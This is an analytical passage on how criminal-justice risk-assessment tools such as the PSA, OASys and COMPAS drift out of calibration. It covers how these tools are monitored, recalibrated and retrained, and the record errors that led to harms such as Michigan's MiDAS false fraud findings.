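Montana and colleagues fitted the six-factor regression separately to each group to check whether reducing everyone's odds by the same factor would correct the overprediction. The intercept, which sets the general level of risk, fell from −0.770 to −1.696. That change alone would multiply everyone's odds of arrest by about 0.4. But several of the weights also changed, so a single correction would not be enough. A positive weight raises the predicted chance of arrest, and a negative weight lowers it.

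| Factor | Weight in the older group | Weight in the younger group |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.651 | 0.615 |
| Low self-control | 0.300 | 0.325 |
| Family poverty | 0.209 | −0.112 |
| Single caregiver | 0.162 | 0.675 |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.498 | 0.453 |

The weights for sex and self-control were stable. The change for poverty might be due to chance, but the changes for single and immigrant caregivers were large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. Which weights changed depended on the other variables in the model, so little can be concluded from any one change.

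A base-rate correction multiplies everyone's odds by the same number, so it can't change how people rank. It can also make some scores less accurate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants have missed a hearing before. Of these, 40% miss their next one, compared with 10% of the other 800, so the base rate is 16%. The court then introduces text reminders, which mostly help people who forget. The two rates fall to 20% and 9%, and the base rate falls to 11.2%. The correction lowers the 40% score to 31%, which is still far too high, and the 10% score to 7%, which is now too low and further from the true 9% than the original score was.

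Montana and colleagues suggest updating tools more often, giving recent records more weight, and adding measures of the social forces that affect a whole generation. To give recent records more weight, a tool could halve a record's weight every five years, so that one from 15 years ago would count an eighth as much as a new one. This could track a gradual change in the link, which reweighting by *x* cannot do, but it leaves less data to learn from. It also assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, and many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed. The third suggestion has not worked so far, as adding neighbourhood conditions at ages 9, 13 and 17 did not reduce the bias.

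Sampson argues that updating models is not enough, because they also need to account for how the links change. This argument is most convincing for long-range predictions. Nobody can check a forecast of arrests up to the age of 24 until the person turns 25, and by then the next generation is already in court. A bail tool predicts behavior only until the case ends, so its owners can learn about a change much sooner.

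The Chicago study predicted arrest up to eight years ahead in a general sample of people, most of whom had little or no contact with the police. It did not test any tool in use. Deployed tools usually score people already in the justice system, predict over shorter periods and rely heavily on criminal history, which reduced the bias in this study. The size of the error in Chicago is therefore a poor guide to its size in a bail court. Montana and colleagues still expect similar problems in deployed tools and call for studies of people with arrest or conviction records.

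### Moving a tool to another place: Cook County

Most evidence from deployed tools comes from comparing how they perform in different places. The American funder Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool, from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, hoping it would work anywhere. The PSA uses nine facts about a defendant's age, charges and record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

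Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, adopted the PSA in 2015. In August 2019, The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* compared the county court's figures for people released between October 2017 and December 2018 with the figures in the tool's training documents.

| Outcome during release | Training documents | Cook County |
|---|---|---|
| New criminal activity, highest score | 55% | 24% |
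| New violent crime, flagged for violence | 7% | Under 1% |

The gap matters because Cook County recommended detention for people with the highest score. At the rate in the training documents, holding 100 of them would prevent 55 from offending and needlessly jail 45. At the Cook County rate, those numbers would be 24 and 76. A judge might reasonably accept the first result but not the second.

Some of the gap may not reflect a difference in risk. The training figures count people whom police rearrested, while the Cook County figures count people who faced new charges, and not every arrest leads to a charge. The county's judges also kept more than half of "high risk" defendants in jail until their cases ended. If they held the most dangerous, the people they released would offend less than the whole group. But detention is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If judges held half of the top-scoring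 group, those held would have needed an offending rate of 86% to bring the group's average up to 55%, or about 70% if judges held two-thirds.

A spokesman for the New Jersey courts told The Appeal that differing release rates might partly explain why results vary so much between places. New Jersey released 96% of defendants, and 14% of those in its highest risk category were rearrested for violence. Kentucky released only 69%, and its rate of violence among flagged people was 3%. But Cook County released 84% and had a lower rate than Kentucky, so differences in policing, charging and the defendants themselves probably matter as well.

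The PSA overestimated risk in Cook County, but in New Mexico it underestimated one risk and overestimated another. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) covers 10,872 felony cases from two of the state's judicial districts. Among people with the highest score for missing court, 51.5% missed a hearing, compared with 40% in the data used to build the PSA. Among those with the highest score for new criminal activity, the rate of such activity was about 40%, compared with 55% in the original data.

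The two districts also differed from each other, with 35% of people missing court in the First District and 21% in the Thirteenth. First District defendants scored about half a point higher on average, and each extra point went with roughly eight more people in 100 missing court. Differences between the defendants, as far as the PSA measures them, therefore explain only about four of the 14 percentage points between the districts. The rest must come from things the score does not capture, such as court procedures, distance from the courthouse or the way clerks record absences.

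Lovins and Magnuson (2026), in *Validating the Public Safety Assessment in Multnomah County*, checked the tool in the Oregon county that includes Portland, using 7,077 people's assessments from June 2023 onwards. In the top-scoring group, 43.2% missed court, close to the 40% in the development data. Comparing these results with New Mexico's shows why a base-rate correction can fail for a real tool.

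| Share who missed court | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, two districts | 10.0% | 51.5% |
| Multnomah County | 14.5% | 43.2% |

No single multiplier would convert the New Mexico rates into Multnomah's, because Multnomah's rate is higher at the lowest score and lower at the highest. The groups are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Part of it may arise because the New Mexico study covered only felonies, while Multnomah's included misdemeanours and counted an absence only if the judge issued a warrant. Even so, a judge who applied one place's percentages in the other would be using the wrong rates.

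The order of the scores has held up better in new places than the percentages. In both New Mexico and Multnomah, people with higher scores generally missed court more often, although Multnomah's AUC was a modest 0.633, and only 0.587 for felonies. In another Illinois county, Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found that new criminal activity rose fairly evenly with each step up in score. Similarly, the Center for Justice Innovation's *Risk Assessment and Misdemeanor Validation in Cook County* (2018) found that a different tool predicted reoffending well among people charged with misdemeanours, but that its risk categories needed adjusting to fit local defendants.

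Defenders of the PSA can fairly reply that it was only meant to sort people into groups. Lovins and Magnuson stress that it does not give an individual's probability of missing court or of a new arrest. An Arnold Ventures spokesman told The Appeal that local officials can consider local factors when deciding what each risk level should lead to. That reply is good if officials know their local rates and little depends on the score. Multnomah's judges use the scores only to decide how closely to monitor people after release, and the county leaves the violence flag out of the judges' reports because other places have found that it exaggerates risk. The reply is much weaker where the top score leads to a jail recommendation. As Montana and colleagues point out, a tool can correctly pick out the riskiest people in a group even though none of them is very risky.

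### "Zombie predictions" after bail reform

Logan Koepke, a policy analyst at the research group Upturn, and David Robinson argue that bail reform itself makes older data misleading. Bail tools learn from years in which courts did little to help people return. When reform adds text reminders and other support, more people turn up, but the tool still predicts the old rate of absence. Judges may then detain people whom the reform would have made safe to release. Koepke calls these outdated estimates "zombie predictions". The Appeal reports studies in which text reminders cut missed court dates by as much as 25%. If a group that missed 40% of its court dates saw that full reduction, its rate would fall to 30%, while the tool's training data would still show 40%.

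The mechanism is sound, and it is an example of concept shift. But reform can also raise these rates. When courts stop relying on money bail, they may release people they would once have held, including some who are more likely to miss court or offend. If the PSA's nine facts do not capture what made judges hold those people, the rates within each score group will rise. We cannot tell from the argument alone whether this increase would outweigh the decrease from reminders.

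Cook County's low rates of offending followed a reform, but the available comparison cannot show that the reform caused them. The rates came from the months after September 2017, when an order took effect requiring the county's judges to impose the least restrictive conditions that would bring people back to court and protect others. They were compared with national training data, not with Cook County before the order, so the difference could be due to the place instead. The comparison also concerned new offences, which a reminder about a hearing would not obviously prevent. New Mexico's figures count against any general claim that old data overstate how often people miss court, since people there missed court more often than the PSA's development data would suggest.

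A proper test would follow one court through a reform and compare people released before and after it who had the same score and spent a similar length of time on release. It would also need to identify the people whom the court would previously have detained, because including them could make the released group riskier and hide an improvement in attendance. Until someone does this, Koepke and Robinson's argument is a good reason to distrust a tool's old percentages after a reform, but not to assume that they are too high.

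The same caution applies to the OASys formulas in England and Wales, which analysts fitted to people supervised under the rules in force before October 2026. People who now go unsupervised in the last part of their sentence might reoffend more because nobody is checking on them, or be convicted less often because fewer officials are watching. Nobody can test even the one-year predictions against a full year of outcomes under the new rules before October 2027.

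## Monitoring and updating a model in use

Whoever runs a model has to keep checking whether it is still accurate. Some checks take a day, but the most important one, comparing predictions with what people went on to do, takes years.

### What analysts can check now and what they must wait for

Each month, analysts can compare new cases with the data used to build the model, such as the share of people under 25 or the share of forms with a blank answer. A sudden jump in blank answers usually means something has broken, and staff may be able to fix it that week. Analysts can also track the average score, the share of people above a threshold and the override rate, which is how often staff go against the score.

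Checks on inputs, scores and override rates don't measure accuracy. Text reminders of court dates can make predictions wrong without changing the inputs or scores. An influx of young men can change both even if the predictions are still right. A rise in overrides from 5% to 15% could mean that the tool has got worse or that a new manager trusts it less.

To measure the accuracy of a two-year prediction, analysts need two years of follow-up plus time for the courts to convict. *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending* (Emeagi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) cites a median of 769 days from offence to conviction for sexual offences in the third quarter of 2022. If a man offends at the end of the two-year follow-up, a court will typically convict him more than four years after probation staff scored him. Charges come sooner, so a rise in them can serve as an early warning and a reason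 to investigate. But the rise may reflect a change in policing, so it is not a sound basis for changing the model's weights.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Suppose a court releases 800 of 1,000 defendants and detains the other 200. If 80 of those released offend, their offending rate is 10%, but nobody knows how many of the 200 detained would have offended. The rate for all 1,000 could be anything from 8%, if none of the 200 would have offended, to 28%, if all of them would have. Collecting more data of the same kind does not narrow that range.

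The gap is widest for people with high scores, because courts detain more of them. If judges release the safest of these people, as they may have done in Cook County, the tool will appear to overestimate risk even if its estimates were right for the whole group.

Differences between judges can help estimate how many detained defendants would have offended if released. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and two judges each see 100 defendants. The stricter judge releases 60, of whom 5 offend, and the more lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 offend. If the lenient judge would release everyone the stricter judge would, the extra 30 releases account for 9 extra offenders, so about 30% of the people whom only the stricter judge would detain would offend if released. A real estimate would need far more cases, and it would not cover the people whom both judges detain.

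Probation data also lack some outcomes. When Craik and colleagues checked predictions of serious reoffending, about 20% of people left the two-year follow-up early because a court jailed them for something else or they were recalled to prison. Half of those who left did so within 72 days. Among people whom a screening tool identified as likely to have learning difficulties, 38% left early. The study's measure of ranking adjusts for these gaps, but it assumes that people who left would have offended at about the same rate as similar people who stayed. That assumption is doubtful when people left because they were already in trouble. The published reoffending rates don't adjust for the gaps, so a man who spent most of the two years in prison for burglary counts as someone who did not commit serious violence.

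### Decisions that change later data

Acting on a score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 40% of a group would reoffend under ordinary supervision, and intensive supervision cuts that to 25%. The tool correctly predicts 40%, but officers then supervise the group intensively and 25% reoffend, so the tool looks badly calibrated. If analysts retrain it on these results, it will score similar people at 25%, officers will use ordinary supervision again, and reoffending will return to 40%. Setchi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their models of serious violence, which do not account for the extra supervision and support that the riskiest people already receive.

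Supervision can also increase recorded reoffending. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two similar groups commit a minor offence, but only one group has scores just high enough for close supervision. If officials detect 60% of the offences in that group and 30% in the other, the recorded rates will be 12% and 6%, although both groups offended at the same rate. Each conviction then goes on the person's record and raises their next score. This feedback has probably become more important in England and Wales since October 2026, when how closely people are supervised began to depend more on their risk scores.

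Adding a new input to a model can create a new feedback loop. Setchi and colleagues found that violence in custody was by far the most precise indicator of later serious violence among men. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to later commit serious violence. The researchers recommend adding prison incidents to future predictors. This would improve predictions somewhat, but only people in custody can have a prison incident on their record. If a high score helps to put someone in prison, they can then acquire a record of incidents that raises their next score.

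Public bodies can make feedback easier to detect by recording what staff did in response to each score. Without this record, analysts cannot tell a wrong prediction from a successful intervention. The record also lets them compare people who had the same score but different supervision. The comparison will be imperfect because officers choose whom to supervise closely for reasons the score may not capture.

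### The 2024 revalidation of the OASys predictors

In their 2024 revalidation, Craik and colleagues followed 81,258 people who began a community sentence or left prison on licence between July and December 2018. They counted offences committed over the next two years that had led to a conviction or caution by 2 November 2022. The table shows the results for the predictors then in use. The violence predictor covers only people with a full OASys assessment, and the two sexual predictors cover only men with a history of sexual offending.

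| Type of reoffending | Predicted | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 50.3% | 46.5% | Well calibrated |
| Violence | 36.9% | 36.7% | Well calibrated |
| Serious non-sexual violence | 1.63% | 1.68% | Well calibrated |
| Contact sexual offences | 1.05% | 2.16% | Very large miscalibration |
| Indecent images of children | 0.84% | 1.50% | Large miscalibration |
| All serious offences | 1.76% | 2.19% | Small miscalibration |

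The calibration verdicts depend on the ratio between the actual and predicted odds. Predictions count as well calibrated if the two differ by less than 25%, or if the difference is not statistically significant, whatever its size. A doubling counts as a very large difference.

The general predictor overestimated reoffending by 3.8 percentage points, and by 6.3 points among people with scores from 50% to 74%, so "well calibrated" is a generous description. The analysts chose people from 2018 partly to avoid the effects of COVID-19, but everyone's two-year follow-up still ran at least three months into the pandemic. Lockdowns and court delays may therefore explain some of the overestimate.

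The general predictor did much worse in a second test, on everyone who was on probation on 30 June 2018. Many of these people had already gone months without reoffending, which lowers their risk, but the formula does not account for that time. It overestimated reoffending by 13 to 17 points in the medium, high and very high bands. In 2009, Ministry analysts had developed a version that accounts for time without reoffending, and its largest error in the same test was about 7 points. HMPPS had not introduced this version because it lacked the resources, a problem that better monitoring would not have solved.

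Good overall calibration can also hide errors for particular groups. The formula for serious non-sexual violence was almost exactly right on average, but its predictions were too low for Black people (about 1.7%, against an actual rate of 2.7%) and people of mixed ethnicity (2.1%, against 3.3%), and too high for women (about 0.85%, against 0.57%). The actual rates count proven offences, so differences in policing and charging may explain part of the gaps between ethnic groups. If so, raising Black people's scores to match the recorded rate would build those differences into the tool.

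### What went wrong with the sexual reoffending predictors

The contact predictor implied that about 62 of the 5,921 men with a history of sexual offending would commit a proven contact sexual offence within two years, but 128 did. For indecent images, the predicted number was about 50 and the actual number was 89. The images predictor still ranked men very well, with a C-index of 0.857. The C-index is a version of the AUC that allows for people being followed for different lengths of time. The contact predictor's C-index was only 0.676, down from 0.763 in research published in 2021.

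Emeagi and colleagues traced the contact predictor's weaker ranking to a change in what counted as a contact offence. Analysts had built the predictor on data from the early 2000s, when the term meant offences such as rape and sexual assault. The Sexual Offences Act 2003 created new offences such as grooming a child, and the Serious Crime Act 2015 added sexual communication with a child. Although people often commit these offences online without ever meeting the victim, HMPPS guidance told staff to treat them as contact offences. The data used to build the predictor did not include them.

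For men already on probation in June 2018, the predictor's C-index was 0.784 for offences against adults, 0.666 for direct contact offences against children and only 0.596 for indirect offences against children. Men tended to repeat the same kind of offence. Those with more past offences against adults were less likely to commit an indirect offence against a child, yet those past offences raised their contact scores.

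The new offences may also explain the underprediction. Emeagi and colleagues report that 1.37% of these 22,231 men committed a proven contact offence, compared with a predicted 0.95%. They call this well calibrated, although a gap of that size would count as a small miscalibration under the revalidation's thresholds. Without the indirect offences, the actual rate was 0.73%, which is below the prediction. The problem was also growing, as the share of men on probation with an indirect offence against a child on their record rose from 13% in 2018 to 19% in 2022.

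The larger gap among people starting supervision may come partly from how long the analysts waited for convictions. They allowed about two years after the follow-up, whereas the original work on the serious reoffending predictor seems to have allowed about one. If the sexual predictors were built in the same way, the analysts would have counted convictions that came too late for the original data.

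Emeagi and colleagues set out three remedies: warn staff about the weakness, move indirect offences from the contact predictor to the images predictor, or build a separate predictor for them. HMPPS announced that it would move the indirect offences in a policy addendum that shares the research's title, *The Actuarial Prediction of Sexual Reoffending*. New versions of the predictors had replaced the old ones by January 2025.

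The change raised the contact predictor's C-index from 0.664 to 0.743, but mostly because the new version predicts an easier outcome. When both versions predict only direct contact offences, their risk bands rank men almost equally well. The images predictor improved more. Among men in its top band, the rate of indirect offences against children rose from 1.9% to 2.7%, so the band now picks out men at higher risk of these offences. However, the band's rate of image offences fell from 10.6% to 9.0%.

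HMPPS kept the old versions in use while it prepared the change, which it expected to take ten weeks from publication. It argued that the wrong percentages did not compromise its practice, because staff manage people by risk band. That argument is reasonable for direct contact offences, where the ranking was still good, but less convincing for the combined score for serious reoffending, which adds the percentages for violence, contact offences and images. Suppose a man scored 1.2%, 1.0% and 0.7% respectively. His total of 2.9% would put him in the lowest band, which ended just below 3%. If the correct contact score were 2.1%, his total would be 4.0%, in the next band up.

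### The six-year lag

The people in the revalidation began supervision in 2018, and the Ministry published the results in 2024. Follow-up took two of those six years, waiting for convictions to come through took about two more, and analysis, review and publication took the rest. The formulas were much older, since analysts had built the general predictor on people from early 2002.

HMPPS correctly says that it reviewed the sexual predictors "relatively quickly" after introducing them in 2021, but the Sexual Offences Act was already 18 years old by then. A rule that any new offence triggers a review of the affected predictors would have exposed the mismatch without any reoffending data. Analysts could also shorten the wait by publishing one-year results first and adding a new group of people every quarter.

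A better algorithm would not remove the lag. Setchi and colleagues' study of serious violence, published in December 2025, followed people for nine years, from 2015 to 2024, so a full test of its predictions on new people would take another nine. The researchers recommend explainable boosting machines, which were barely more accurate than logistic regression. Their greater benefit may be easier updates. The method adds up a separate curve for each factor, and analysts can adjust a curve after training if they know that something has changed. The researchers also recommend more frequent updates, with monitoring built into the system.

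### How many cases it takes to notice a change

Suppose a tool predicts that 3% of a group will commit a serious offence, but the true rate has risen to 4%. Analysts usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a change, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cases they need is about

*n* = (1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97) + 0.84 × √(0.04 × 0.96))² / (0.04 − 0.03)² ≈ 2,500.

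A court with 250 such cases a year would need ten years. Each year during that time, a third more people would be harmed than the tool predicted, and the court's figures might still look like chance. If the 3% is an estimate from an earlier group, analysts need about 5,300 cases in each group.

The revalidation included only 153 men of mixed ethnicity with a history of sexual offending. The contact predictor implied about two proven offenders among them, and there were three. Even if the true rate had been double the predicted rate, the test would have missed the difference more often than not. The images predictor implied about three proven image offenders among the 823 Asian, Black and mixed-ethnicity men, and there were none. On that basis it counts as well calibrated for these groups, but there were too few cases to tell.

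Instead of updating a model on a fixed schedule, analysts can use drift-triggered updating, in which a monitoring system runs regular checks and signals for an update when a measure crosses a threshold. Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. If analysts run a separate test every month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they will get at least one in about 46% of years, even if nothing has changed.

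A running total of the difference between actual and expected offenders detects small, persistent errors better than checking each month separately. Suppose a service has 250 cases a month and expects 3% of them, or 7.5 people, to offend, but the actual average is 10. An excess of 2.5 in one month is well within the range of chance. After ten months, the total excess is about 25, roughly three times the typical chance variation. The alarm threshold still has to allow for repeated checking, which raises the chance of a false alarm. An alarm should lead to an investigation rather than automatic retraining, because the cause could be a broken form, a new law or a change in policing.

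### Recalibrating

When analysts find that a model is wrong, the least disruptive response is to recalibrate it. This works well if the model still ranks cases accurately and its error is similar at every level of risk. Recalibrating takes less data than building a new model, and the simplest version multiplies the predicted odds by a constant to correct for a new base rate.

It would have only partly fixed the contact predictor. Multiplying every man's odds by 2.1 would have corrected the overall rate. But judging from the published figures, it would have raised the average score in the high band from about 1.8% to 3.6%, when the actual rate was 2.9%, while leaving the low band slightly too low. A more flexible correction is

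log(new odds) = *a* + *b* × log(old odds),

where *a* moves all the scores up or down and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. This can fix errors that grow or shrink with risk, but as long as *b* is positive it still can't change the ranking. It would not have helped the predictor to identify men at risk of online offending.

Recalibration can also disrupt decisions that depend on fixed percentage cutoffs. If it puts hundreds more people above the threshold for closer supervision, managers have to find more staff or raise the threshold.

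### Retraining

If the weights are out of date, analysts need to retrain the model on recent outcomes. Retraining can improve the ranking, but it requires many more cases. It can also teach the model the effects of past supervision and make it worse for a small group even as its average performance improves.

An update to one tool can affect others too. According to Statewatch, the OASys formulas for violence and for general reoffending use scores from the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. If analysts changed the scale's scores without refitting those formulas, a person's violence score could also change. Analysts therefore need to test every tool that uses the scale's scores.

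Even a successful update changes the results for many individuals. Suppose an old model is wrong about 210 people in 1,000 and a new one is wrong about 200. The new model might correct 60 old errors and make 50 new ones, so 110 people would get a different result while the total number of errors fell by ten. Two people with identical records could then receive different supervision because staff assessed one a week before the update and the other a week after. An officer may also see someone's score fall from 55% to 48% and think the person has made progress, when only the model has changed.

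Updating a model can move many people into different risk bands, as the revised sexual predictors show. On the 2018 data, the images predictor's top band grew from 858 men to 1,096, and its bottom band shrank from 14,869 to 12,783. HMPPS promised staff guidance on reviewing individual assessments. The fairest approach is to rescore everyone still affected by an old score, starting with those whose supervision or liberty depends on it. Where that would take too long, staff should at least record which version produced each score and avoid comparing scores from different versions.

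### Withholding a score

A tool can also withhold a score when a case is too unlike the data used to build it, which computer scientists call abstention. This works when a case is visibly unfamiliar, such as a defendant from an age group that the data barely covered, but not when people who look familiar have started to behave differently, because their records don't show the change.

Staff then have to assess the case without a score, which takes time, and they have to know that a missing score does not mean the risk is low. The contact predictor gave no score to women or to men without a history of sexual offending. In the combined score for serious reoffending, women with such a history received a small fixed amount for contact offences, and everybody else without a contact score received nothing. Yet about 200 of these people committed a proven contact sexual offence within two years,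 compared with 128 of the men the predictor did score. Their individual risk was very low, at about 0.27%, but there were more than 75,000 of them.

### Withdrawing the model

Withdrawing a model makes sense when it no longer ranks people usefully, or when its errors do serious harm and analysts cannot correct them soon. Withdrawal stops new errors immediately, but decisions based on the old scores remain in force until someone reviews them. Staff must then rely on their own judgement or an older tool, which may be less accurate. The contact predictor predicted offences against adults well but online offences against children poorly. Withdrawing it completely would have lost useful information, but leaving it in place without a warning meant staff could rely on it for men whose risk it could barely rank. HMPPS could have told staff to disregard it for online offences as soon as analysts found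 the problem, and kept using it for the rest.

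## Wrong data and uses the system was not built for

A well-calibrated model will still misjudge someone if it receives the wrong facts about them. An officer may type 12 previous convictions into the form instead of 2. Or the form may match the file, but the file is years out of date or belongs to somebody else with the same name. Even when every fact is right, staff may use the tool for a decision it was never built to inform. Comparing the form with the file will reveal the typing mistake, but not an error in the file or a use the tool wasn't built for.

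### Slips and disagreements

An officer who makes a slip would accept the right answer on seeing the source document, but many questions on risk assessments have no such answer. Hamilton and Ugwudike (2023) point out in *Behind the numbers* that probation officers use discretion in scoring many of the OASys items that can change over time. To judge whether somebody's accommodation is suitable, an officer may have to weigh safety, overcrowding and trouble with neighbours, so two trained officers can visit the same flat, record it accurately and still give different answers.

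Researchers call agreement between assessors inter-rater reliability. Moore (2015), in *A compendium of research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System (OASys)*, includes it in a list of desirable features for any risk and needs assessment. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases on which two assessors agree, can be misleading. If each of them says that 10% of people have a temper problem, they will agree on 82% of cases even if they answer at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

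kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With 90% observed agreement, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is much less impressive than 90% sounds.

*Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) shows that disagreement can also be systematic. The researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files on two risk tools. Experts who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they were working for the defence, and the gap was wider on the tool that left more to judgement. Clearer scoring rules might have helped, but checks on data entry would not have, because none of the experts had mistyped anything.

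### How far one wrong answer moves a score

Suppose an assessment has 30 fields and staff get each one wrong 2% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 45% of cases contain at least one (1 − 0.98³⁰). The true figure could be lower, because errors tend to cluster on forms that someone filled in hurriedly or from the wrong file. At the extreme, if each form were either entirely right or entirely wrong, only 2% of cases would be affected, though those forms would be unusable.

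Most single errors do little harm, but a few matter a great deal. In a logistic regression, each answer multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. If a wrong "yes" doubles the odds, a person whose score should be 20% goes from odds of 0.25 (0.2/0.8) to 0.5, which is a score of about 33%. The table shows the effect of the same mistake on people at different levels of risk, where a score of 25% or more leads to closer supervision.

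| Correct score | Score with the wrong answer | Effect on supervision |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None |
| 15% | 26% | Wrongly increased |
| 20% | 33% | Wrongly increased |
| 30% | 46% | None, already above the threshold |
| 60% | 75% | None, already above the threshold |

The score of the person at 60% changes by 15 percentage points, the second-largest change, but their supervision stays the same. The mistake changes the outcome only for people whose correct score is between about 14% and 25%. A wrong "no" halves the odds, so people would fall below the threshold if their correct score was at least 25% but under 40%.

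Managers can use this to decide what to recheck. If 200 of 1,000 people have scores so close to the threshold that an error in this answer could move them across it, staff can recheck that one answer for each of them. That takes 200 checks, compared with 30,000 to verify every field for everyone. The checks should include people on both sides of the threshold, because the recorded score may already be wrong.

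### Glenn Rodríguez and the OASys complaints

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times article by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler, describes how a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 because of a high score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. His record of rehabilitation was nearly perfect. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, but the company keeps the weights secret, so he could not show the board how much the error affected his score. He returned in 2017 with the same score, argued for release despite it, and won.

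In Wexler's longer account in the Washington Monthly, *Code of Silence* (2017), the disputed answer is an assessor's "yes" to whether Rodríguez appeared to have notable disciplinary issues, although he had gone a decade without an infraction. Rodríguez compared forms with other prisoners and told Wexler that another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff changed the same answer. This is one prisoner's report, but the board needed this kind of evidence, and the company could have produced it in minutes.

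The question also mixes fact and opinion. An assessor could defend the "yes" by pointing to older infractions, since the question is only about how things appear. Another COMPAS question, quoted by The Society Pages, is whether the person is a suspected or admitted gang member "based on the screener's observations". A "yes" to that is hard to prove wrong, because the screener's suspicion is enough to justify it.

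People assessed with OASys describe similar problems. Some told Statewatch that their reports listed the wrong offence, the wrong number of offences or a co-defendant's conduct as their own. Several Black and minority ethnic people said assessors had given them a "gangs" label without evidence. One man who challenged an increase in his score said staff then accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct that resembles his crime. When staff treat a complaint as a sign of risk, the record becomes almost impossible to correct. Hamilton and Ugwudike note that officials may also withhold OASys results they consider sensitive, which can make it difficult for people to see their records.

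These accounts show that the errors occur, but not how often, because people with a grievance are more likely to come forward. Few studies have measured error rates in the records that feed risk tools. Lageson and Stewart (2024), in *The problem with criminal records*, compared official state records for 101 Americans with background checks sold by private companies. On the checks that federal law regulates, 60% of people had at least one false entry and 90% had at least one omission. Courts and prisons rely mainly on official records, which may have a far lower error rate, but the study could not test those records because it used them as its standard. It does show how many errors can arise when someone copies a record or matches it to a name.

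Records that were accurate when written can also be out of date by the time they are used. Hamilton and Ugwudike cite a prisons inspectorate audit that found almost 20% of Black and minority ethnic prisoners had no OASys assessment completed or reviewed in the previous year. One prisoner said, "Oasys is who I was, not who I am now."

### MiDAS: correct wages, false accusations

In the most thoroughly reviewed failure of this kind, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer program, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), find claimants guilty of fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. MiDAS, which did not learn from data, followed fixed "logic trees" that the agency supplied, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

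When an employer's wage report seemed to conflict with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, were found guilty of intentional fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant denied any intent. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could seize tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who did not respond to a questionnaire sent to her online account, was billed $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties.

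Many of the apparent conflicts came from the way MiDAS calculated weekly income. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claim benefits by the week. The court ruling *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, published by vLex, explains that MiDAS averaged a claimant's income over the whole quarter. A roofer might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job and truthfully report no earnings for the other eight. Averaging gives $500 in every week, so the roofer seems to have hidden $4,000. The employer's figure and the roofer's claim are both correct, but a quarterly total can't show what someone earned in a particular week.

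Missing and outdated records made the problem worse. The agency sent Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires to an address she had left, treated her silence as fraud and took $5,983.71 from her. Mendyk had misreported her wages, she said by mistake, and had a duty to update her address. She later admitted the alleged fraud in a settlement, but her silence was not evidence of intent either way, because the questionnaires had gone to an old address. A Detroit Free Press investigation, republished by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, found that some records were lost in the move from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. In another case, a claimant had faxed in a form, but MiDAS could not read the database that stored scanned documents, and a judge reversed the finding of fraud.

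The 93% in that headline comes from a partial review, in which 20,965 of 22,427 findings did not hold up, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The full review, reported in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered cases that claimants had not appealed.

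| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then a member of staff | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, that is roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70%. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported an even worse figure from appeals, where the state auditor found that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud decisions that reached them. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the full review is a better measure of MiDAS as a whole.

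A reversal does not necessarily mean that the claimant was entitled to the money. The agency said that most of the people concerned had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. Its own interim figures for cases involving staff cast some doubt on this. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in those cases to averaging wages over a quarter, a method that cannot establish whether anyone was overpaid. The accusation of fraud was wrong whether or not there had been an overpayment. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

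### Prisoners released by mistake

Automation multiplied the errors in Michigan, but ministers in England and Wales have proposed AI as a fix for human errors. Prisons there released 262 people by mistake in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before. A minister told Parliament that there were about 57,000 routine releases in the same year, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). That is about one mistake for every 218 routine releases.

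Owens (2026) studied 35 cases for the government in *Independent Review into Releases in Error* and found four recurring problems: miscalculated sentences, missed information, wrongly recorded court outcomes and mistaken identity. Several cases began with one wrong or overlooked field.

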